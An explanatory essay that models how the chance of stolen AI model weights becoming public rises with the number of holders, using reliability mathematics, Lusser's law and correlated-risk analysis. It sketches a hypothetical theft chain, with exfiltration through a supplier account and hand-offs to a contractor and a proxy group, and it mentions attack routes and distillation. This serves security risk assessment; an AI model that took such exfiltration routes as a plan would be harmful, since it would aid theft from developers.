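# How the risk of public release grows as stolen AI model weights pass through more holders

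## Holders, leaks and public release

An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weight files and enough hardware can run the model. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) are among its developer's most valuable assets, and both governments and criminals have reasons to steal them.

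Stealing model weights does not by itself make them public. A state that steals them would normally prefer to keep them to itself. But it may share them with its own agencies and companies, some of those may pass copies on, and any holder can let its copy leak or publish it. Each additional holder adds ways for the weights to reach the open internet, and nobody can take them back once they are there.

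### What a thief gets

A frontier model has so many weights that the files run to terabytes, according to a 2024 study by RAND, an American policy institute, on how to protect them. The files are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief pays none of that. A thief does need computing power to run the model, which the study puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

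Weights are also easier to keep track of than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques that improve models, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. A given file has a definite set of holders, even if they are hard to identify, whereas nobody could list everyone who knows a given training trick.

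Copying the file leaves the original in place, which has made it hard for lawyers to apply theft laws. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, uploaded some of its source code to a server in Germany. A federal appeals court threw out his conviction under a stolen property law, partly because he had not deprived the bank of the code. In 2018, New York's highest court upheld his conviction under a state law. According to *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018), a note by the law firm Willkie, it was enough that he meant to control the use of his own copy, and the statute allowed a rightful owner and a wrongful user to have control at the same time.

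Every theft, gift or sale of model weights adds a copy, and the previous holder still has theirs. A thief who promises to delete a copy cannot prove having done so. Because nothing goes missing, the victim may not notice the theft. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

### From one party to five

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so the chain of holders below is hypothetical.

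A laboratory finishes training a model and stores the weights on its own servers. Another country's intelligence agency gets into the network through a supplier's account and, over several weeks, sends the weights out in small pieces to a machine it controls. Two parties now have the weights. The laboratory's copy has not changed, and its staff notice nothing.

The agency has plenty of hackers but few of the chips or engineers needed to run such a model at scale, so it gives a copy to a national AI company that has them, which becomes the third holder. The company wants the model for a specialised job, such as searching software for flaws, and hires a contractor, which becomes the fourth holder when it takes a copy to its own offices to work faster. The contractor also works for a proxy group, hackers who act for the state without belonging to it and make money on the side through extortion.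 One of the contractor's engineers gives the group the files, making it the fifth holder. The agency chose to give the company a copy, probably knew about the contractor, and may never learn about the proxy group.

Secrecy now depends on all five holders. The laboratory and the agency may both have spent a great deal on guarding their copies, but neither can secure the proxy group's file server. Then a member of the group falls out with the others and posts the files on a public file-sharing network, which ends the secrecy for everyone, including the state that stole them.

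A *holder* is any party with a usable copy of the weights under its own control, whether or not it obtained the copy lawfully. The laboratory counts as a holder, so the chain ends with five holders, one of them lawful.

A *leak* happens when a copy passes to a party that the original owner did not authorise. All four handovers in the chain were leaks, including the agency's gift to the national company, which the agency approved but the laboratory did not. If the laboratory had instead placed a copy with a cloud provider of its choice, and the provider controlled that copy, the number of holders would have risen without a leak. Unauthorised access alone is not a leak either. California's 2025 law on frontier developers (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) lists unauthorised access to weights, modification of them and exfiltration (carrying them out) as separate events, and only exfiltration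 gives the intruder a copy.

*Public release* is the point at which anyone can download a copy. People also call this a "leak" in everyday speech. RAND researchers wrote in 2024 that at least one top model of its time, and arguably two, had been "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model that had appeared online and one from the French company Mistral. Under the stricter definition, both are public releases. They are consistent with there being no confirmed thefts, because someone who received a copy lawfully can also post it. A leak in the stricter sense may have no visible effect for years.

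Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also puts the critical boundary at the public download. Before that point, a developer can still update the safety filters, monitor how people use the model, or shut it down. Afterwards, people can copy, alter and rehost the model out of the developer's sight. Websites can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. For scale, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, counted more than three million downloads a month for a single model that OpenAI had deliberately released.

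A published model can become impossible to withdraw within hours. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and put it back up. Once a model is public in this way, guarding any particular copy no longer limits who can get it.

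### Who counts as a holder

Most people who use frontier models are not holders, because they have no copy of the weights. They use an app or other software that sends requests to the developer's machines, where the model runs. Customers who can fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) through the developer's interface are not holders either, since they have no copy and the developer can cut off their access.

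Such a customer can *distil* the model by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation among its routes of attack, which seems right for a company worried about losing its lead. But distillation does not add a holder of the original weights, because the distiller gets only a new set of weights with some of the old model's abilities. It cannot publish the original, which it never had.

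Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A party that has the encrypted weights but no key is not a holder, because it can neither run the model nor publish anything useful. But it is closer to becoming one than it appears. It has already finished the slow and conspicuous part of the theft, moving terabytes out of a building, and a key is short enough to write on a slip of paper. It becomes a holder when it buys or steals the key, and this may cause no unusual traffic on the laboratory's network.

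Unlike a group without the decryption key, a proxy group with readable files but no chips counts as a holder. It can't run the model, but it can still upload the files.

When a contractor logs in to a client's machines and works there, the client is the holder, because the contractor has no copy under its own control. The contractor's staff are additional people who could steal the client's copy, so the arrangement raises the client's risk without adding a holder. The client can limit the damage with what RAND calls copy-resistant interfaces, which let people use the weights without being able to read them all out. If the contractor takes the files to its own servers, as in the invented chain, it becomes a holder, with its own security and its own other customers.

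An agency with copies at three sites is one holder, since one party controls all three, but the extra copies still affect its risk of a leak. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways around a good security system, and a backup in a regional office may be such a copy. It seems simplest to use one risk estimate for the agency that covers all its sites. Counting each site as a separate holder may be better if the sites answer to different commanders with different rules. Doing both would overstate the risk, because an estimate that already covers three sites would be counted three times.

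### How a copy gets out

RAND researchers identified 38 routes by which an attacker could get access to model weights, including unpatched software, bribed staff and armed break-ins. To assess the chance of public release, it is enough to sort these routes by whether the copy goes to one new party or to everyone.

| How the copy gets out | What happens | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside theft | An intruder copies the files | One more holder |
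| Insider theft | An employee or contractor with access takes a copy | One more holder, unless the insider posts it |
| Sale | A holder sells a copy and keeps its own | One more holder per buyer |
| Deliberate sharing | A holder gives a copy to an agency, company or ally | One more holder per recipient |
| Accident | Someone sends the files to the wrong party, or leaves a server open to the internet | One more holder, or public at once |
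| Deliberate publication | A holder posts the files for anyone to download | Public at once |

The table shows only what usually happens. An outside thief who wants to embarrass the laboratory will publish straight away, and a buyer may turn out to be a journalist. Accidents are the least predictable. If a server is left open for an afternoon, the owner may close it before anyone finds it, but WizardLM 2 was copied after being online for not much longer than that. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack, especially those that only the most capable states could mount, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

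Model weights that are stolen, sold or shared usually remain secret from the public. The harm comes later, from what the new holder does with its copy, and the new holder may be much less careful than the old one.

### A chance per year

A careful holder can quite easily keep the weights secret for a year, but keeping them secret for twenty is harder, even if nothing about the holder changes. Accounting for this requires an *annual probability*, the chance that something happens in any one year. A holder's *release rate* is the annual probability that its copy becomes public.

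Floods are the familiar example, and the US Geological Survey works through one in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A house stands where a flood of a certain size has a 1 percent chance of coming in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 26 percent. The way to get there is through the chance of escaping. The house stays dry for one year with probability 0.99, for two years with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and for thirty years with 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, which is about 0.74. The remaining 0.26 is the chance of at least one flood. For an annual probability *p* and a period of *t* years, the formula is

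1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

Adding 1 percent thirty times gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts periods with two or more floods more than once.

For a holder with a release rate of 1 percent a year (an invented figure, for illustration), the formula used for the house gives about a 5 percent chance of release over five years and 26 percent over thirty.

If a holder has a 1 percent chance each year of releasing the weights, its copy could still become public next month. The same is true of a "100-year flood", a term that misleads people into expecting a hundred years between floods. A thousand years of records should contain about ten such floods, but USGS points out that some would come 15 or fewer years apart and others 150 or more.

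However, much less is known about holders than about rivers. Hydrologists estimate their 1 percent figure from long series of measurements, and USGS runs more than 7,500 gauges to collect them. Nobody has comparable data on parties holding stolen weights, so a release rate is a judgement, and probably a rough one. The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same from year to year. That isn't quite true even for rivers, because building on the land around a river changes how it floods. A holder's rate could change much faster, after a change of government or a round of unpaid salaries.

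Small chances of a leak can add up across holders as well as over years. In the invented chain, the laboratory's copy may be very secure and the proxy group's barely secure, with the agency's, the company's and the contractor's somewhere in between. The question is how the number of holders and the security of each determine the overall chance that the weights become public.

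## Combining the risks of several holders

Suppose *n* parties hold copies of the same weights, with release rates *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The weights become public as soon as any one copy does, so the combined risk is the chance of at least one release. Two simple ways of calculating this chance from the separate rates can give results that differ by a factor of nine when there are ten holders.

### The two formulas

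The *weakest-link model* sets the total risk equal to the risk at the least secure holder:

total = the largest of *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ

The *series model* starts from the other side, with the chance that nothing happens. The first holder keeps its copy from becoming public for a year with probability 1 − *p*₁, the second with probability 1 − *p*₂, and so on. Secrecy survives only if every holder keeps it, so the model multiplies these chances together and subtracts the result from one:

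total = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ)

Multiplying the holders' probabilities is correct only if the holders are independent, meaning that knowing whether one has released the weights doesn't change the probability that another will.

The formulas give different results for two holders with yearly release rates of 10 and 20 percent (invented figures, like all the rates in the examples below). In a hundred runs of the same year, the more careful holder keeps the weights secret in 90. Because the holders are independent, the less careful one also keeps them secret in 80 percent of those 90 runs, which is 72. In the other 28 runs the weights become public. The weakest-link model gives 20, because it leaves out the 8 runs in which only the more careful holder released them. Adding the two rates gives 30, because it double-counts the 2 runs in which both holders did.

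This is the same multiplication that gave the chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage, with holders in place of years. If the rates stay constant, one formula covers both. Over *t* years the total is

1 − [(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ)]^*t*

Holders and years have the same effect in the formula, so it can be convenient to count in *holder-years*. A holder-year is one holder keeping a copy for one year. Under the formula, ten equally secure holders over five years (50 holder-years) have the same total risk as one such holder over 50 years.

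The weakest-link figure is still useful as a minimum. If the least secure holder releases the weights, they are public whatever the others do, so the total risk can't be lower than that holder's rate, whether or not the holders are independent. If the holders share a cause of failure, the total may be closer to this minimum than the series formula suggests.

### Lusser's law

Missile engineers had to solve the same problem in the 1940s, and they began with the weakest-link model.

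Germany launched the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, against Britain in the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten all failed. They exploded on the launch pad or came down too early, in the English Channel, even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts and paid careful attention to detail. The design team had assumed that the whole would be as reliable as its least reliable component. This was too optimistic, because a more reliable component could still fail on a flight where the less reliable ones survived. The team then tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which was even less accurate. The mathematician Erich Pieruschka eventually helped them arrive at the product rule. This sequence of attempts comes from a textbook footnote that relies on Bazovsky, an early writer on reliability, and is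 reproduced on the website Technocrazed.

The rule is usually called Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, but accounts of his role conflict. Høyland and Rausand describe him as a mathematician called in as a consultant by Wernher von Braun's group, whose missile was the V-2 rocket. The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, by a journalist who had interviewed Lusser, instead presents him as a former warplane designer who was the engineer of the V-1, which seems more likely. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, dates the discovery to tests of the V-2. Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit Lusser and Pieruschka together. These differences don't affect the formula, and Kopp, too, says it replaced a "weak link" model that did not work.

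Lusser's law is the series model applied to machines. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions, a definition that *Reliability is a new science* (2026) traces to the AGREE report, a founding document of the field. Under Lusser's law, a system's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, provided that the parts fail independently and the system needs every one of them, an arrangement engineers call "in series". A holder's reliability, in this sense, is its chance of keeping its copy from becoming public for a year.

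The product of many numbers slightly below one is smaller than most people expect. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99 percent reliable, would succeed about 60 percent of the time, and one with 300 would succeed about 5 percent of the time. Carhart also calculated that to keep a missile's failure rate to 5 percent, the designer can allow each component a failure rate of 1 percent if there are five components, but only 0.1 percent if there are fifty. The same numbers apply to a state that has stolen weights and will tolerate a 5 percent chance per year that they become public. With five holders, each can have an annual release rate of about 1 percent. With fifty, each must have a rate of about 0.1 percent, including the holders the state knows least about.

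Under the series model, an improvement by any holder lowers the total risk, though some holders' improvements lower it much more than others'. If the group were exactly as strong as its weakest link, only the worst holder would have reason to improve. This weakest-link view lasted a long time among engineers and affected how they spent money. *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) reports that they tended to apply it to complex electronic systems.

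Engineers can also improve reliability by adding a backup, which doesn't help people guarding a secret. If a missile has two guidance systems that each work 75 percent of the time, and the second takes over when the first breaks down, the missile fails only if both do. That happens one time in sixteen, and Carhart gives the reliability of the pair as 94 percent. Parts arranged this way are "in parallel". Copies of model weights are in parallel as protection against loss, because a backup in another building survives a fire in the first. For secrecy, however, they are always in series, because one holder that posts the files makes the weights public no matter how well the others guard their copies.

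### Unequal holders and similar ones

Give the first four holders in the invented chain (the laboratory, the agency, the company and the contractor) release rates of 1, 3, 10 and 20 percent a year, purely as an illustration. The chance that all four keep the secret for a year is

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.69

which leaves a 31 percent chance of public release. Over five years the chance of keeping the secret is 0.69 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.16, so the chance of release is 84 percent. The contractor alone accounts for 20 percent in one year and 67 percent in five. (The V-1 team's second idea, the average, would give 8.5 percent in one year, which is less than half the risk at the contractor alone.)

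Suppose there are ten fairly careful holders, each with a 2 percent annual risk of public release. The total annual risk is 2 percent under the weakest-link model and 18 percent under the series model.

| Illustration | Weakest link, one year | Series, one year | Weakest link, five years | Series, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four holders at 1, 3, 10 and 20% | 20% | 31% | 67% | 84% |
| Ten holders at 2% each | 2% | 18% | 10% | 64% |

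In the first row, the weakest-link model underestimates the total risk but correctly identifies the holder that contributes most to it. If the contractor deleted its copy, the one-year total would fall from 31 to 14 percent, whereas deleting the laboratory's copy would lower it only to 30 percent. A very careless new holder can also be more likely to release the files than all the earlier holders combined. If the proxy group gets the files and has a release rate of 40 percent, the total rises from 31 to 59 percent.

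In the second row, all ten holders are equally risky, so removing any one of them lowers the total only from 18 to 17 percent. Lowering it to about 10 percent would require halving the release rate at all ten holders or removing five of them. The total therefore depends mostly on the worst holder when security is very unequal, and mostly on the number of holders when security is similar.

However, the worst holder does not always contribute most of the risk, even when security is unequal. Suppose one careless company has a release rate of 10 percent and fifty well-run offices have rates of half a percent each. The total is 30 percent, and the fifty offices alone would produce 22 percent. An investigator who visited all the sites would probably focus on the careless company, which is twenty times as risky as any one office, even though the offices together account for most of the danger.

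The weakest-link model is most misleading when a holder is deciding whether to share. It implies that giving a copy to one more party adds no risk, as long as that party is no riskier than the riskiest existing holder. A state with copies at ten careful agencies could add ten more, and the estimate would stay at 2 percent. In the series model, the eleventh holder adds 1.6 percentage points and the twentieth brings the total to 33 percent. Each decision to share can look harmless if the person making it compares the new holder with the existing ones instead of asking how much risk it adds.

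### Rates that simply add

Annual probabilities are awkward to combine because they have to go through the product formula. Statisticians often use a continuous rate instead, which measures how fast the risk comes in at each moment. If a holder's continuous rate is λ (the Greek letter lambda) per year, then its chance of keeping the secret for *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*)

where e is the constant 2.718. To convert an annual probability *p*, take λ = −ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small risks the two numbers are almost the same: an annual probability of 1 percent corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.01005. For larger ones they drift apart, and 20 percent corresponds to 0.223. The continuous rate is the higher because it is the average number of releases per year that would occur if the holder could release the weights again and again, whereas the probability only registers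 whether there was at least one.

Multiplying powers of e means adding the exponents, so continuous rates for independent holders simply add. With Λ (capital lambda) for the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λₙ, the total chance of release over *t* years is

1 − e^(−Λ*t*)

Engineers also use Lusser's law in this form. *Reliability and Maintainability (RAM) Training*, a NASA manual (Lalli, Malec and Packard, 2000), gives the example of a device with three parts that fail at rates of 7, 5 and 6 per thousand hours. The rates add to 18 per thousand hours, so over ten hours the exponent is 0.18 and the device has an 83.5 percent chance of running without a failure.

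For the four holders in the example, the continuous rates are about 0.010, 0.030, 0.105 and 0.223, which add to 0.369. With this total, the formula gives 31 percent for one year and 84 percent for five, as before. Because the rates add, it is also easy to calculate each holder's share. The contractor contributes 60 percent of the combined rate, the company 29 percent, the agency 8 percent and the laboratory 3 percent.

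Dividing the combined rate by the largest single rate also gives a quick check on the weakest-link model. The ratio is about 1.7 for the four unequal holders, so together they are about as risky as 1.7 contractors. For the ten similar holders it is 10. The weakest-link model is a fair approximation only when this ratio is close to 1.

Many people skip the logarithms and add the annual probabilities. The sum is never too low, and for independent holders a sum of *S* is too high by at most *S*²/2. When the sum is 10 percent, the error is at most half a percentage point. For the ten similar holders, the sum is 20 percent and the true figure is 18. For the four unequal holders, the sum is 34 percent and the true figure is 31, an error that is still tolerable given how rough any estimate of a release rate must be. Adding fails over five years, when the four holders' annual probabilities sum to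 an impossible 170 percent. A reasonable rule is to add when the sum is below about 20 percent and to use the product formula otherwise.

### The argument that release is nearly certain

The series model is the basis of a common line of thought about stolen secrets: if more and more parties hold the weights, they are bound to get out eventually. Set out as steps, the argument is:

1. Every holder adds some risk. No party's release rate is zero.
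2. The risks accumulate, across holders and across years.
3. The risks do not fall with time.
4. The time window, meaning the period in which a release would still matter, is long.
5. So the weights will almost certainly become public while it still matters, and each new holder makes this happen sooner.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold with suitable numbers. At a release rate of 1 percent per holder per year, release becomes as likely as not after 69 holder-years and 95 percent likely after about 300. Thirty holders would reach 300 holder-years in ten years, and five holders would take sixty. But people usually state the premises without numbers, and each premise could be true in a form too weak to support the conclusion.

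**Every holder adds some risk.** Hardly anyone would dispute this, since every organisation has employees and makes mistakes. But the argument needs at least some holders to have release rates well above zero. Ten holders that each had a one in ten thousand chance of a release a year would together have only about a 1 percent chance of one in a decade. Nuclear material is a good test because states have had strong reasons to guard it for decades, so its history suggests how low a determined guardian can get the rate. Stolen hacking tools are another test because, like weights, they can be copied without removing the original.

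The risks accumulate in full only if the holders are independent. Ten agencies that all rely on the same flawed file-transfer software are in some respects more like one holder, so ten risks of 2 percent would combine to less than 18 percent. The relevant evidence is whether past losses came from separate mistakes at separate organisations or from a shared cause. Cases of stolen hacking tools are useful here because more than one party sometimes had the same tool. These cases also bear on whether the formula understates the risk, since holders can create further holders, each of which adds a term.

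The formula with a constant rate is convenient, but it assumes that the risks do not fall with time. Engineers have found that this assumption can be wrong, and Lalli and colleagues call the constant rate "an observation and not a physical law". In one test they describe, of 7,575 electronic parts, there was one failure every 145 hours early on, but only one every 2,300 hours once the weak parts had failed. Anyone who had extrapolated from the early period would have overestimated the later failure rate by a factor of about sixteen.

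The V-2 had a similar history. By Carhart's account, only two of the first eighteen succeeded, but after years of testing and some 62,000 changes, those Germany fired at London and Antwerp worked 75 or 80 percent of the time. When Americans fired captured V-2s after the war, with help from German technicians, the success rate fell to 47 percent. The rate at which stolen weights are released also depends on who holds them, so one holder's rate does not carry over to the next.

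A holder's release rate could fall because it learns to guard its copy better, moves the files offline after the first rush of use, or loses interest and wipes the disks. The rate could also rise, as staff leave and the files come to seem less sensitive. The chance of eventual release depends heavily on how quickly the rate falls. Suppose the combined continuous rate starts at 0.10 a year and halves every year. The yearly rates are then 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.20, so the chance that the weights ever become public is only 18 percent. Suppose instead that the rate falls more slowly, to half its starting value in the second year, a third in the third and a tenth in the tenth. This sum grows without limit, so release is still certain eventually, but the chance is 25 percent after ten years, 40 percent after a hundred and 53 percent after a thousand.

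The premise is stronger than the argument needs, because eventual release is certain even if rates fall, as long as they don't fall too fast. Long records are the natural evidence of how fast rates fall. The longest is for nuclear material, and it covers periods when states improved their security and at least one when a nuclear state collapsed.

**The time window is long.** Whether this is true depends more on the rest of the AI industry than on the holders. If other developers publish models of equal ability within a year or two, a release after ten years does little harm, and the risks that build up over those ten years don't count. The evidence for or against a long window is how quickly open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download) catch up with the best secret ones.

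### What certainty in the limit leaves open

If the annual chance of release, *p*, is constant and above zero, the chance of release within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, which approaches 100 percent as *t* grows. The limit is the same whether *p* is 50 percent or one in a million, so it can't help anyone decide how worried to be about the next decade. The table gives examples, including the two worked out above.

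| Combined chance of release per year | Chance within ten years | Years until release is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 693 |
| 1% | 10% | 69 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 |
| 18% (ten similar holders) | 87% | 3.4 |
| 31% (four unequal holders) | 98% | 1.9 |

The weights eventually become public in every row. In the top row, though, they would probably stay secret for longer than the state that stole them exists, while in the bottom row they would probably be released within two years. Anyone who claims that release will come soon is assuming something about the combined rate, even if they haven't estimated it.

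Lusser himself seems to have made this kind of mistake. In the mid-1950s he was in charge of reliability at von Braun's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama. He told the journalist Reid Collins, who wrote The American Spectator's article, that "man can never go to the moon", because too much could go wrong and the probabilities multiplied. He died in January 1969, a few months before the first landing. His formula was correct, but it takes the reliability of each part as given and doesn't predict how good engineers will make the parts or how many backups they will fit. Collins nevertheless thinks that people have given Lusser too little attention, and points to the space shuttle. Most flights came back safely, but two of the five shuttles were lost in the programme's first 22 years.

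## Holders whose risks are linked or unknown

The series formula is correct only if the holders are independent, and real holders often are not. They buy from the same suppliers, run the same software and hire from the same small pool of specialists. *Linked risks* are risks that tend to occur together because the holders share a cause of failure or an unknown failure rate.

### Limits on the total

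Two limits hold however the holders affect one another:

the largest of *p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ ≤ total ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + ... + *p*ₙ (or 1, if the sum is greater)

For the two holders with yearly rates of 10 and 20 percent, the chance that at least one releases the weights in a given year is 28 percent if their risks are independent. It is 20 percent if the careful holder releases them only in years when the careless one does too, and 30 percent if they never do so in the same year.

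That is much nearer to 30 than to 20, and the same is true of any group whose rates are small. The table gives the one-year total for ten holders, each with a 2 percent release rate, under different assumptions about how their risks are linked. All the figures are illustrative.

| Ten holders at 2% a year each | Total for one year |
|---|---|
| Whenever one releases the weights, they all do | 2% |
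| Half of each holder's risk comes from one cause that affects all ten | 11% |
| A tenth of each holder's risk comes from such a cause | 17% |
| Independent | 18% |
| No two ever release the weights in the same year | 20% |

Someone who wrongly assumes that holders are independent can overestimate the total yearly risk by a factor of nine, but can barely underestimate it. The possible underestimate grows over longer periods. Over five years, the risk could be as high as 96 percent, compared with 64 percent for independent holders. But reaching that limit would require that no two holders both release the weights in that time. It is hard to think of a reason why that would happen, whereas there are plenty of reasons why releases might coincide.

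### One contractor, three agencies

Suppose, again with invented figures, that three agencies each have a 2 percent annual chance of releasing the weights through their own mistakes. They all hire the same company to maintain their servers, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that an intruder gets through the company into all its clients' networks and publishes the weights. Each agency then has an annual release rate of 6.9 percent. Putting that rate into the series formula three times gives a total of 19 percent, but this counts the break-in at the company three times. Counting it once gives the correct total of 11 percent.

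If each agency had hired a different but equally careless company, the 19 percent total would be right. If they had hired nobody, the total would be 6 percent. Sharing a supplier is therefore safer than having three similar ones, but more dangerous than having none. Linked risks lower the total if each holder's rate stays the same, but many links raise those rates, so links between holders are not necessarily good.

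Holders' risks are also linked when every site runs the same flawed software. An intruder who knows of the flaw can get into all ten agencies, but gains nothing from a second copy of the same file. The risks are linked too when only a few thieves are capable of stealing the weights, since a thief who already has them has no reason to steal them again.

Engineers usually worry about shared causes because they can make backups fail together. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of the plane's redundant hydraulic systems. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts the typical share of such common-cause failures at a tenth of all failures. For two backups that each fail 2 percent of the time, a shared tenth raises the chance of losing both nearly sixfold, from 0.04 percent to about 0.23 percent. For ten holders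 of a secret, however, the same share lowers the chance of at least one leak from 18 percent to 17, as the table shows.

The remedies are reversed as well. Jones recommends components with different technologies and manufacturers, and no shared control, power or location. But if ten holders of a secret use different security systems of equal quality, there are ten sets of flaws, and a flaw in any one system may be enough to expose the secret. A state that wanted to keep stolen weights from becoming public would probably do better to require every holder to use the same well-tested system. Better still, it could keep a single copy that the other agencies log in to, so that there is only one holder.

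### More guards, more holders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Any new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards who know that others are on duty may become less careful, which he calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may start to run the site in riskier ways, which he calls overcompensation.

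Sagan explains the first danger with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes. A second engine can keep the plane in the air if the first one stops, but each added engine is also another that could explode or catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. If each engine had a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight (an invented and alarmingly high figure), a plane would crash 1 percent of the time with one engine, 0.8 percent with two, and 1.2 percent with three, so two engines would be safest. Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

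Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe the assassination of Indira Gandhi in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. In 1984, officials sent extra security staff to the Indian prime minister's residence after death threats that followed her crackdown on Sikh separatists. She refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, and on 31 October two of them killed her. One was a long-standing favourite and the other a new arrival. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of the thefts.

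In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are, and that the results depend heavily on the numbers one assumes. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, and the force's effectiveness never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force soon became almost perfectly effective. He also noted that a larger force can post guards in pairs, so that a single traitor is never alone with anything dangerous.

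A rule that two people must act together relies on their risks being independent. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. By Bunn and Sagan's account, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three effects. Traitors among the guards made the system backfire, shirking made that worse, and overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. Since the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it can't confirm that they hold for real guards. Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed while their number grew, and infiltration rose faster than the number of guards. The assumption of fixed capacity looks relevant to stolen weights, because a state security service overseeing a growing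 list of agencies, companies and contractors may be in a similar position.

Much of the debate about guards is over whether the benefits of an extra guard outweigh the dangers. That question hardly arises for holders, because an extra holder does nothing to stop the existing holders' copies from getting out. Only the harmful half of the aircraft example applies to holders, where one engine is enough to destroy the plane. This is the series model. Sagan's argument is still useful for estimating a single holder's rate, because it gives a reason not to assume that an agency with twice as many guards is twice as safe.

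Shirking means that a new holder can make release by the existing holders more likely, which the series formula doesn't account for. A company that knows nine other parties have the weights may protect its own copy less carefully, since any release would be hard to trace to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten holders would have a 2 percent rate of release if it were alone, and that each additional holder multiplies everyone's rate by 1.1. With ten holders, the rate is then 4.7 percent each, and the total is 38 percent instead of 18. This can only happen if the holders know about one another. In the invented chain, the agency may never learn that the proxy group exists, in which case it wouldn't shirk because of that group.

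The design writer Don Norman argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that excessive security can be dangerous, because the most dedicated workers will defeat protective rules that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. An analyst who needs to run a stolen model tonight and finds the secure server busy may copy the weights to an insecure machine.

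### Not knowing the rate

Even if holders have no contact, common supplier or common enemy, their risks can be linked if the person estimating the risk is unsure about something that applies to all of them.

Suppose ten independent holders each have a 20 percent chance of releasing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Now suppose the analyst does not know how well agencies of this kind guard stolen files. They are equally likely to be all careful, with a 1 percent chance of release each, or all careless, with a 39 percent chance each. The average chance per holder is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one release is 10 percent if the holders are careful and 99 percent if they are careless, which averages about 54 percent.

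The totals differ because the average rate describes neither case well. Ten careless holders pose little more risk than five, since one release is enough. Ten careful holders are far safer than ten average ones. The chance that none of the ten releases the weights is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and the average of this over the possible rates is always at least as large as its value at the average rate. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore always lowers the total, compared with treating the average as known.

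This meets the definition of dependence. At first, the chance that a given holder will release the weights is 20 percent. If another holder releases them, the analyst should be 97.5 percent sure that the careless case is the true one, and the chance for the given holder rises to 38 percent, even though neither holder has influenced the other.

Uncertainty that is separate for each holder has no such effect. If a separate coin toss decided whether each holder was careful or careless, the total would again be 89 percent. Some of the uncertainty about a state that steals weights and its partners is surely separate, because a ministry and an extortion gang have little in common, but much of it is probably shared. No outsider has measured how well any party guards stolen weights, so an estimate that is too high for one agency is likely to be too high for its sister agencies.

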